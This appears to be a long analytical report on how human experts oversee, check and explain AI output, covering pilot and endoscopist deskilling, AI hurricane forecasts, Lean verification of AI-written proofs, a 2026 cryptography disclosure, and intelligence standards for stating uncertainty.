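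Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. They could mostly still fly by hand, though only 2 of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, switched off.

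The pilots had more trouble when they had to keep track of their position without a computer map, work out the next navigational step or notice a failed instrument without an automatic warning. All of them had learned to navigate with radio beacons, but none still practised it. When they navigated this way, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, and the average deviation in those 5 was 4,686 feet.

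The researchers also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 percent of the time when flying by hand without a flight director. Those whose thoughts wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. Paying attention to the automation may therefore help preserve the skills needed to supervise it, though less attentive pilots might have been weaker navigators anyway.

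Casner and colleagues didn't test the pilots before they had automation or compare them with pilots who had flown without it, so their study can't show how much skill the pilots lost because of automation. But its results match those of the 1971 experiment on which skills are vulnerable. An interpreter's work is almost entirely cognitive, and noticing a failed instrument when no alarm sounds is about the closest thing in aviation to noticing a wrong answer from an AI.

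None of these studies measured whether the same people catch fewer of an AI's errors after a year of working with it. The long-term record of radiologists checking scans that an AI flagged for blood clots can't settle the question either.

### Trainees who start with AI

Experienced interpreters can draw on what they learned before AI arrived, but their successors may not be able to. Bainbridge (1983) reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this concern to people who supervise AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own. Someone who delegates a task from the start may never become expert enough to oversee it. Intelligence agencies have similar worries about junior analysts.

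The little direct evidence available doesn't support this fear. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had learned without it. But they studied only six endoscopists and used existing records, so differences between individuals could explain the result. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors also showed no loss after using AI, but each had already done at least 100 colonoscopies without it.

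AI might well teach some skills and prevent others from developing. A trainee who sees a mark around every polyp gets thousands of labelled examples, which should help her recognise polyps, but she gets less practice at searching for them. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance over the bowel wall when they used AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the AI's marks instead of for polyps.

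A hospital could test this by randomly assigning new trainees to learn with or without AI for a year, then giving both groups the same examination without AI. The examination should include cases that the AI gets wrong, because trainees who learned from its marks may have learned to make the same mistakes.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most common proposal for preserving skills is to schedule unaided work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual at night unless managers were present, so at least some of them would have welcomed the idea. A 2025 letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommends regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The letter has the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling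 risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

The Polish centres already did about half of their examinations without AI, which is a demanding version of this schedule. If the fall in detection was real, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. The Japanese centre had a similar mix and saw no decline. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided work, so nobody knows how much is enough. The 1971 study of pilots suggests only that cognitive skills need more frequent practice than manual ones.

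Working without AI can also harm people. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of patients before they had AI and 39.5 percent with it, so without AI they might miss a polyp of that size in about 8 more of every 100 patients. Interpreters who work from documents or images can avoid this harm by practising on old cases, or by recording their own answer before they see the AI's.

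An agency could also plant errors in the AI's output to keep interpreters alert and measure how many they catch. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting it. By the break-even formula, an interpreter needs a ratio of 99 when the AI is right 99 percent of the time. If the agency plants errors in a tenth of the cases, the output she sees is right only 89 percent of the time, and a ratio of about 8 would be enough. An interpreter who adjusts to what she sees will override far too many correct answers.

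Planting an error in only one case in 1,000 would hardly affect an interpreter's trust in the AI. But measuring the share of errors she catches to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 errors, and so about 100,000 cases. Separate test sessions that use mistakes the AI really made are probably better. Interpreters will be more alert in a test than in everyday work, so their scores would be an upper limit on the share of errors they normally catch.

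The main argument for rotating interpreters is that people can't stay attentive for long. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation for people who oversee AI agents, but they don't test it. Frequent rotation also means that new people must catch up more often. Manual operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, and an interpreter who takes over during a developing crisis would need similar time.

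For trainees, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose periodic sessions without AI and formal tests of competence. An agency could also reserve some cases for trainees to work through unaided, with a senior interpreter checking the result. No study cited here tested this, but it follows from Bainbridge's point that people learn how a process behaves by working with it and seeing the results. Simulators can supply some of that experience, including experience of events too rare to meet on the job. They can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended using them to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses.

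### Which skill an interpreter still needs

Losing a skill may not matter if the AI that replaces it is better than any person and always available. Few people mind that accountants have become slower at adding columns of figures. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation", since a doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can attend to other things. They consider this unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

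The objection is fairly strong when the danger is that the AI becomes unavailable. Suppose the system is down 1 percent of the time, and deskilling has cut the interpreter's unaided accuracy by 10 percentage points. The outages then cause one extra error in every 1,000 cases, a small loss compared with the gain from a much more accurate system. The harm is greater if outages come at the worst times. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire mentions cyber-attacks as one way doctors could suddenly lose their AI, and a defence ministry might lose its AI in the first hours of a war.

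Keeping up the interpreter's unaided skill doesn't solve the harder problem of a misleading AI. If the AI's output is superhuman, even an interpreter at her best can't check it by working out the answer herself. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the person who monitors it has "an impossible task" and can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. She noted that a computer could use methods its operator can follow, but that these may be less efficient.

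In colonoscopy, an interpreter still has useful work to do, because the software can mark a polyp only if the camera shows it. Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current devices don't warn the doctor when part of the bowel wall hasn't been in view, or when the camera is coming out too fast. Even if the software caught every visible polyp, the doctor would have to give it a complete view and know which parts the camera had missed.

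Similarly, the sepsis nurse needs to notice a misfiled blood result, but she doesn't need to estimate the risk of sepsis as well as the software does. More generally, an interpreter of superhuman output needs to know what evidence the AI had, what it lacked, and how well it has done on similar cases.

This kind of knowledge may be hard to keep without doing the work. Bainbridge thought that people understand a process only by using their knowledge and seeing the results. The airline pilots had more trouble keeping track of the situation than handling the controls. An agency could reasonably let its interpreters forget how to produce the AI's answers, provided it regularly tests whether they still notice when an important input is missing or wrong.

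## Experts vouching for AI results in weather forecasting, mathematics and cryptography

AI now outperforms leading human experts in parts of weather forecasting, mathematics and cryptography, yet people still explain its results or vouch for them. What these people can add depends on how the results can be checked. Hurricane forecasts can be compared with what the storm did within days. A computer can check a mathematical proof, provided somebody has correctly stated what it should prove. The latest discoveries in cryptography are also mathematical, but their discoverers are keeping the details secret, so nearly everyone else has to take their word for them.

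### Hurricane forecasts, scored within days

Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center forecast where storms will go and how strong they will be, acting as interpreters between AI models and decision-makers such as the emergency managers who order evacuations. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, said it began using AI models in June 2025, according to an AFP story published by eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In 2026 the center added Google DeepMind's model to some of the blends of models that its specialists consult. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

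In WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compares DeepMind's model with the official forecasts. His figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, and run to 6 September 2026. The model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecast, by as much as 30 percent at five days. It had also beaten the official forecast at most time ranges in 2025. The two were about level on storm strength, where HCCA, a program that blends the leading models and corrects their biases, performed best.

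A forecast misses by some number of miles instead of being right or wrong, so the break-even formula doesn't apply directly. The equivalent test is whether specialists reduce the model's average error when they depart from it. For storm paths, they seem to increase it, so an emergency manager who cared only about the average miss would do better to follow DeepMind's map.

The specialists could see DeepMind's forecasts and chose how much weight to give them, so the comparison doesn't show how AI performs against people working without it. The figures also combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, in a year with a record number of Pacific hurricanes. Many of those storms probably threatened nobody, so the averages may be a poor guide to the forecasts that matter most, which are those made in the last days before a storm hits a populated coast.

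Brown argues that the specialist is becoming "more important than ever", because an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. The argument is reasonable, though he has an obvious interest in making it. Amin and colleagues' model also predicts that people help most when they have evidence the AI lacks. The center could test Brown's claim by comparing forecasts made just after a reconnaissance flight with those made before one. If the live data give specialists an advantage, it should be largest just after a flight and for the next day or so. Any such advantage evidently isn't enough to beat DeepMind's model on a storm's path five days ahead.

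Specialists also know which models to distrust for which predictions. Lowry describes a European AI model that predicted storms' paths well in 2025 but predicted their strength less accurately than a simple historical average. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the strength error by two thirds in tests on the 2025 season. But the correction covers only the model's single forecast, and professionals rely more on its ensembles, which are sets of many possible forecasts. Someone who downloaded the ensemble map without knowing this could badly underestimate a hurricane's strength.

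Judging which models to trust may not require a person when forecasts can be checked so quickly. HCCA, a hurricane forecasting system, also weights models by their past accuracy, and it had the best record at predicting storm strength.

When models disagree about a storm, specialists have to decide which to trust. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore in October 2026. According to Michigan Public (2025), DeepMind's model also correctly predicted the path and strength of Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in 2025, when other models disagreed a week ahead. Reporters pick out such successes afterwards, so season averages are better evidence of how much to trust the model.

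### Turning a forecast into advice

The center wants its forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. A storm's predicted path in computer models can shift a long way every 6 or 12 hours and then shift back. The specialists prefer to adjust their forecast gradually until they are sure a shift is real. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency, because evacuations are costly and a steady forecast is easier to act on.

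Suppose four successive model runs put a storm's landfall 0, 80, 10 and 90 miles east of a town, and a specialist always moves her forecast halfway towards the latest run. She publishes 0, 40, 25 and about 58 miles. The emergency manager sees the forecast move about 88 miles in total instead of 230, so he is less likely to order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. But if the storm lands 90 miles east, her last forecast is about 32 miles off, while the model's last run is exactly right.

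In a sense, a specialist who does this is holding back her best estimate. If she already expects to move the forecast further east next time, she believes the storm will land further east than she has published. Unlike a captured interpreter, she wants to help the manager, but he could still lose hours he needed for an evacuation.

Forecasts of Hurricane Lowell, which brushed past Hawaii in September 2026, show that the most accurate forecast is not always the most useful. DeepMind's model had by far the lowest overall error in predicting the storm's path. But its forecasts of where Lowell would pass Hawaii jumped around at first, while the official ones moved steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast settled on the right path sooner.

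Lowell is a single storm, and Lowry gives no evidence that emergency managers make better decisions with steadier forecasts. Existing scores measure what the specialists add to accuracy, but not what they add to decisions. The center could measure this with an exercise based on past storms, giving half of a group of managers the model's successive forecasts and the other half the official ones, then counting late evacuations and unnecessary ones.

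### What a proof checker verifies

A mathematician can have a proof checked before anyone relies on it. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the mathematician writes the theorem's statement and its proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. *Lecture 14*, from an MIT course (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes this as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof, so an interpreter can vouch for the proof without following the argument.

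She still has to check that the code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean also allows zero. Lean accepts that version as a statement, even though it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

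If the Lean code for a theorem states something false, the mistake will come to light as soon as someone tries to prove it, because Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement. It's more dangerous if the code states something true but weaker than the theorem in the paper, because then the proof can succeed and the error can go unnoticed. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a page in Lean's package index, describes a formal statement of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a theory of particle physics, that a two-dimensional toy model can satisfy, although the real problem concerns four dimensions.

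Checking a statement can take a lot of work because the statement depends on definitions that depend on other definitions. The Xena post gives the example of a proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but a human checker needs to read only the 5,600 or so that contain the relevant definitions. Even so, the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

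The author considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a theorem of this kind, because if the code had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real one would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. A definition that was too broad could still go unnoticed, because the list would then include every group it should, along with others.

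The code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by an AI model, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but an official who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer has checked its main result.

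Comparator, a tool also on Reservoir, checks whether an AI's file proves a theorem statement that a person has written in a separate file, and whether the proof uses only permitted assumptions. It catches proofs of a different theorem, but the person still has to state the theorem correctly.

An outsider may not be able to run the check without the supplier's help. Anthropic asked the Xena author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the result until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An agency that wants an independent check should probably pay for its own machine.

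The kernel can have bugs, and AI is good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded to a series of such discoveries. Users can now recheck a proof with several separately written kernels, which are unlikely to all share the same bug. One of these kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that its rules can't lead to a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and that proof under the close supervision of the computer scientist Joachim Breitner.

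In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. AI had written both the proof and con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. This is less circular than it sounds, because the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof and anyone can run the other kernels too. Breitner also had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

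### The physicists who reviewed the Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI had taken the result to a panel of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, which reviewed it before releasing it to others.

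Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that early in November they were checking that the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the Lean version of the proof agreed with the written one. They could leave the logic to Lean, a proof assistant, and concentrate on what the proof meant. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

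In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first a bit too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. This wouldn't count as a success in a catch rate, because the AI's answer was right all along, but the committee found that the evidence was insufficient and supplied what was missing.

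They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the proof. Lean can't detect this, since a proof is equally valid whoever had the ideas. First Proof is a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems. According to its *Third Batch* (2026), about 30 expert referees scored the AI systems' solutions separately for correctness, exposition and attribution, without knowing which system had produced each one.

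Explaining a result also takes more than confirming it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as valuable for the understanding they give as well as the certainty. Someone deciding what research to fund after the Yang–Mills proof would need to know which of its ideas were new and what else they might solve, and an interpreter who knows only that Lean accepted the proof couldn't answer either question.

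The committee's most controversial decision was to withhold the proof while reviewing it. After several weeks of complaints from mathematicians, the committee announced on 9 November that it was putting the Lean proof online (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). On 25 November it released everything else it had, marked as unassessed and accompanied by a list of known problems.

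Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, because a reviewing group can then publish the material with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. Their review found problems that most readers would have missed. But OpenAI had already announced the result, so the delay held back only the evidence, and until it ended nobody outside could check the committee's judgement or OpenAI's claim. A delay would protect the public better if it also covered the announcement. The committee accepts that a group like itself shouldn't set the policy it applies, and wants physicists to settle the question in an open discussion.

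Few officials will act on Yang–Mills theory, and few agencies could recruit a committee this good. But the same division of labour should work for any AI result that comes with a formal proof, such as a proof that safety-critical software meets its specification. The computer would check the proof, and the interpreter would check that the specification matches what the agency needs.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

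Governments have to act on some mathematical results. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and then consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when.

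The public had first heard of this from the government three days earlier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

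Both may be true. A method that takes a government months of computing to break one key would be a serious danger to military secrets and no danger to ordinary shoppers. But a bank's head of security couldn't tell from the notices which description applied to the bank.

Confirmation from an allied government, such as Britain's, would be strong support if its own cryptographers had worked through the mathematics. If they had relied mainly on a US briefing, treating the two governments as independent sources would repeat the radiologists' mistake of counting the same evidence twice.

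The companies named no algorithm, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. Outsiders could therefore check only some of the claims.

| Claim | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| The companies reported weaknesses to the US government | Partly, because the government's account agrees |
| The weaknesses are real | No |
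| The two companies found them separately | No |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | No |
| The newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics | Yes, by reading the standards |
| The weaknesses don't affect those standards | No, because the method might extend to them |
| The companies will switch to those standards by mid-2027 | Partly, by later testing the encryption on their public websites |

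The post-quantum standards are encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and everyone involved recommends moving to them. An official can follow this advice without knowing the details, much as Crawford and Sobel's minister can act on a broad category. But a hospital with 200 computer systems can't replace them all at once, and it can't tell which to replace first without knowing which algorithms are weak. Similarly, Bitcoin's owners can't tell from the joint statement whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the type of mathematics its signatures depend on.

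The companies' assurance that the weaknesses "have always existed" is less reassuring than it sounds, because a flaw in an algorithm's mathematics is as old as the algorithm and somebody else could already have found it. The phrase also implies that officials will have to replace or change the algorithm, since a software update to fix a programming mistake won't be enough.

The companies' changes to their own systems are probably better evidence than their statements. They have brought forward their move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Crawford and Sobel's adviser can send any message without spending anything, but this move will take money and engineers' time, so the companies probably believe that the risk is serious. The earlier move doesn't prove that they are right, or that the danger is no greater than they admit.

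They had good reason to keep the methods secret, since publication would help attackers before defenders could respond. But secrecy makes capture harder to detect. The companies benefit from looking both capable and responsible, and the NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it may have its own reasons to delay disclosure. The people who vouch for the findings therefore also have a stake in how others see them, though none of this shows that anyone has misled the public.

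The companies could prove more without revealing how their methods work. If the weakness lets them forge digital signatures, an outside cryptographer could create a new key and ask them to forge a signature for it. Anyone could check the result in a moment, just as they could check the factors of an enormous number. But this would show which algorithm is weak, and it wouldn't work if the attack is still too slow to carry out.

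Each company could also publish a hash of its findings, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document. When the company released the document, outsiders could use the hash to confirm that the company had the same findings in December 2026. The hash function would have to be one that the new methods don't break, and outsiders couldn't confirm anything until the release.

The Yang–Mills review offers a partial model for the other claims. Cryptographers with security clearance but no ties to either company or to the NSA could examine the findings in secret and publish a judgement on each claim, including whether the post-quantum standards are safe. Unlike most interpreters of superhuman output, they could probably verify the answer if they had access to it, because checking a mathematical argument is usually much easier than finding one. As the physicists advised, someone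 other than the reviewers would set the date for releasing the methods. A release in the first half of 2027 would suit the companies' own systems, but hospitals and small firms will probably need longer.

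## Interviews, exercises and surveys in national security

Officials who had to act on the cryptography disclosure could not examine the evidence themselves, and officials who read secret intelligence usually cannot either. Governments have therefore written detailed rules for how analysts should explain uncertainty. The main public evidence on how analysts and officials handle AI under such conditions comes from a British study based on interviews and an exercise, and from two survey experiments in which people identified aircraft.

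### Standards for stating uncertainty

The Belfer Center (2024), at Harvard, traces the American rules for intelligence analysis to a 2004 law that drew on the inquiry into the September 11 attacks. The current version is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive sets nine standards, several of which describe an interpreter's job. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain what makes a judgement uncertain, separate the underlying information from their own assumptions, and consider alternatives. They must also say when a judgement has changed, and must not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong.

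The US and Britain tie words for probability to numbers. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British scale, the Probability Yardstick.

| US term | Range | UK term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
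| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

A 40 percent chance is "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London, which could confuse an official who reads both countries' reports.

Agencies fix the meanings of probability words because readers disagree about them. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent found in the 1950s that colleagues who had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" took it to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. Definitions don't fully solve the problem. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret sentences from UN climate reports, which use a similar scale. Even with the definitions in front of them, readers gave estimates that differed from the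 official meanings and were typically too close to 50 percent. Printing the numbers beside the words brought the estimates closer to the official meanings.

Analysts also state their confidence, which is separate from probability. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but not that a coup has a 50 percent chance of happening if that figure reflects two unreliable sources that disagree. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is. ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so an American analyst can't write "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely". But according to a research note from the National Intelligence University, US agencies define and use confidence levels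 differently, which confuses both readers and analysts.

The British guidance recommends words over numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, so a figure would look too precise. That reason is weaker for an AI with a long record on similar questions. If the AI is well calibrated, its answers at 96 percent are wrong four times as often as its answers at 99 percent, and an official can't see that difference when an analyst reports both as "almost certain". A superhuman AI could give many answers that fall into that top category.

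### The Alan Turing Institute's exercise

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied how British analysts should present intelligence that comes partly from AI. They carried out the study for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Two British intelligence bodies commissioned it: GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence from all sources.

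Thirty analysts, assessment staff and other officials took part in interviews and focus groups. They wanted AI to sort and summarise material, check sources against each other, find trends too complex for people to spot, and challenge draft assessments. One warned that an agency risked an intelligence failure if it could not use AI on its growing mass of data. The people who read their assessments are short of time and expect to take a confidence rating at face value. One participant said a report "has gone wrong" if it requires skill from its reader.

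The researchers then ran a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies. The officials discussed a fictional threat to an election, using invented results from a plausible AI classification system. They questioned the AI's results much more closely than they usually question other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with results that nobody could explain, and a minority asked how the system had been trained, tested and used before.

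Participants generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They would let its results start an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on them alone. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant knew so little about AI that they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

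This looks like under-reliance, but the exercise can't establish that. The system was fictional, so it had no record to show how much trust it deserved, and no second group received the same intelligence from a human source. Hughes and colleagues also warn that people may behave differently when they know someone is watching. An official in front of colleagues and researchers has reason to look careful, and might ask fewer questions late at night in a real crisis.

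### Reducing many measures to one rating

Officials can't study every technical detail, so Hughes and colleagues propose reducing the details in stages, which they call "dimensionality reduction". The analyst starts with several error measures and the origins of the model and its training data. She simplifies these into two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and combines those into a single "statistical confidence" rating. She then uses the rating to help choose the Yardstick term and write the statement of analytic confidence.

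Suppose a foreign state secretly runs 200 of 10,000 social media accounts, and an agency can use either a strict system, which flags few accounts, or a loose one, which flags more.

| | Strict system | Loose system |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged | 100 | 300 |
| Flagged accounts that are foreign-run | 90 | 190 |
| Foreign-run accounts missed | 110 | 10 |
| Total errors | 120 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 98.8% |
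| Chance that a flagged account is foreign-run | 90% | 63% |
| Share of foreign-run accounts found | 45% | 95% |

If the strict system and the loose one have both performed steadily in the past, they get the same accuracy, consistency and final rating. But an official deciding whether to accuse an account's owner needs the strict system, while one who wants to know the size of the operation needs the loose one. Accuracy is also a poor guide when the agency is looking for something rare. If it were present in only 2 percent of cases, a system that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate.

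The accuracy rating can even rise when the system's flags become less reliable. Suppose the agency uses the strict system in another election where only 20 of 10,000 accounts are foreign-run, and its error rates on each kind of account stay the same. It now flags about 9 foreign-run accounts and 10 innocent ones, so a flagged account is more likely to be innocent than foreign-run. Yet the system's accuracy has risen to 99.8 percent.

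A careful analyst would notice this because she still has all the measures. She could call a flagged account "highly likely" to be foreign-run in the first election and a "realistic possibility" in the second. Hughes and colleagues also want technical annexes available on request, but an official who sees one reassuring rating may have no reason to ask for the annex. It would be safer to choose the measure that fits the decision and, when the official is considering acting on a flag, to report how often the system's flags are right.

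### Corroboration and the expert in the room

The officials in the exercise wanted other intelligence to support the AI's results, preferably evidence that a person could interpret. This is sensible for a system without a track record, but it limits what a superhuman one can contribute. Hughes and colleagues argue for AI mainly on the grounds that it can find patterns that people can't. If officials act only on patterns that ordinary sources confirm, they may have to ignore its most valuable discoveries. The supporting evidence may not be independent either, since an analyst may have found it only because she used the AI's output to decide where to look, or because the AI sorted the documents she read.

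Officials could relax the requirement as the system builds up a record of correct answers. Hughes and colleagues instead expect the demand for assurance to fall as people get used to AI in daily life. They may be right, but familiarity would not justify relaxing the requirement, because a minister who uses a chatbot to plan holidays does not learn from it how well another system detects foreign interference.

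The officials also considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room. One said they couldn't make a policy decision without first discussing the model with an expert. This expert is a second interpreter, explaining the system while the analyst explains the intelligence. Hughes and colleagues recommend short, optional briefings before high-stakes meetings, using the government's network of scientific advisers. Making them optional saves time, but officials who know least about AI may not realise they need one. If only one person in the room understands the model, the others may leave the decision to that person, as the less technical officials did with parts of the discussion.

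### When it is enough to say that AI was used

Participants in the study generally agreed that most final reports only need to mention that analysts used AI. They reasoned that analysts are responsible for examining the AI's weaknesses and allowing for them in their conclusions. More detail could overload officials or lead them to give the AI's contribution too much weight.

The argument works when AI plays a small part, such as helping to check a source. It works less well when the judgement depends on the AI, because it assumes that the analyst can tell how far to trust the AI, which the clinicians in the experiments often couldn't do. The short label would also apply equally to a report for which AI transcribed one telephone call and a report for which AI concluded from 10,000 calls that a coup was coming. As AI spreads, the label will appear on almost every report, and officials will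 learn nothing from it.

Hughes and colleagues accept that the right amount of detail depends on the case, and they ask for formal guidance on when to mention AI at all. Another useful rule would be for analysts to say how their judgement would change without the AI. An analyst might write that an account is highly likely to be foreign-run, but that without the AI's result she would call this only a realistic possibility. The official then knows how much the advice depends on the AI without having to learn any statistics. If no one could have produced the output unaided, the analyst can say that there would be no judgement without the AI.

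American rules already require more than a label in some cases. ICD 203 requires analysts to describe their methods, which would seem to include their use of AI, although the directive never mentions AI. According to Federal News Network, an ODNI standard issued in December 2024 sets out how agencies must cite open-source and commercial information, including AI-powered services. MeriTalk reports that the standard also covers generative AI tools. Citations help preserve a record of where information came from, but they don't show how much a conclusion depends on each source.

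### Which recommendations governments have adopted

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations. Besides the technical annexes and expert briefings, they called for guidance on describing uncertainty in AI-based intelligence, an assessment of analysts' training needs, training for officials, and a formal accreditation programme for AI systems.

It is unclear whether the British government has adopted any of them. The guidance was to come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post created after an inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The government published an explanation of PHIA's Yardstick and confidence ratings in March 2025, 11 months after the study, but it doesn't mention AI. Agencies may have issued classified rules.

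New guidance would need to settle a conflict between existing rules. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) require assessments to use all available and relevant information and to be auditable. Hughes and colleagues argue that ignoring a useful AI tool would break the first rule, but that opaque AI makes the second hard to meet. An analyst could therefore breach the standards either by using a superhuman but unexplainable system or by ignoring it.

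The US has a similar gap. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, a directive on AI in the intelligence agencies, defers to ICD 203 on analytic bias, but ICD 203 contains nothing specific to AI.

### Whether knowing about AI prevents automation bias

The case for training assumes that people who understand AI judge its advice better. Horowitz and Kahn examined this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Each participant identified each of ten aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

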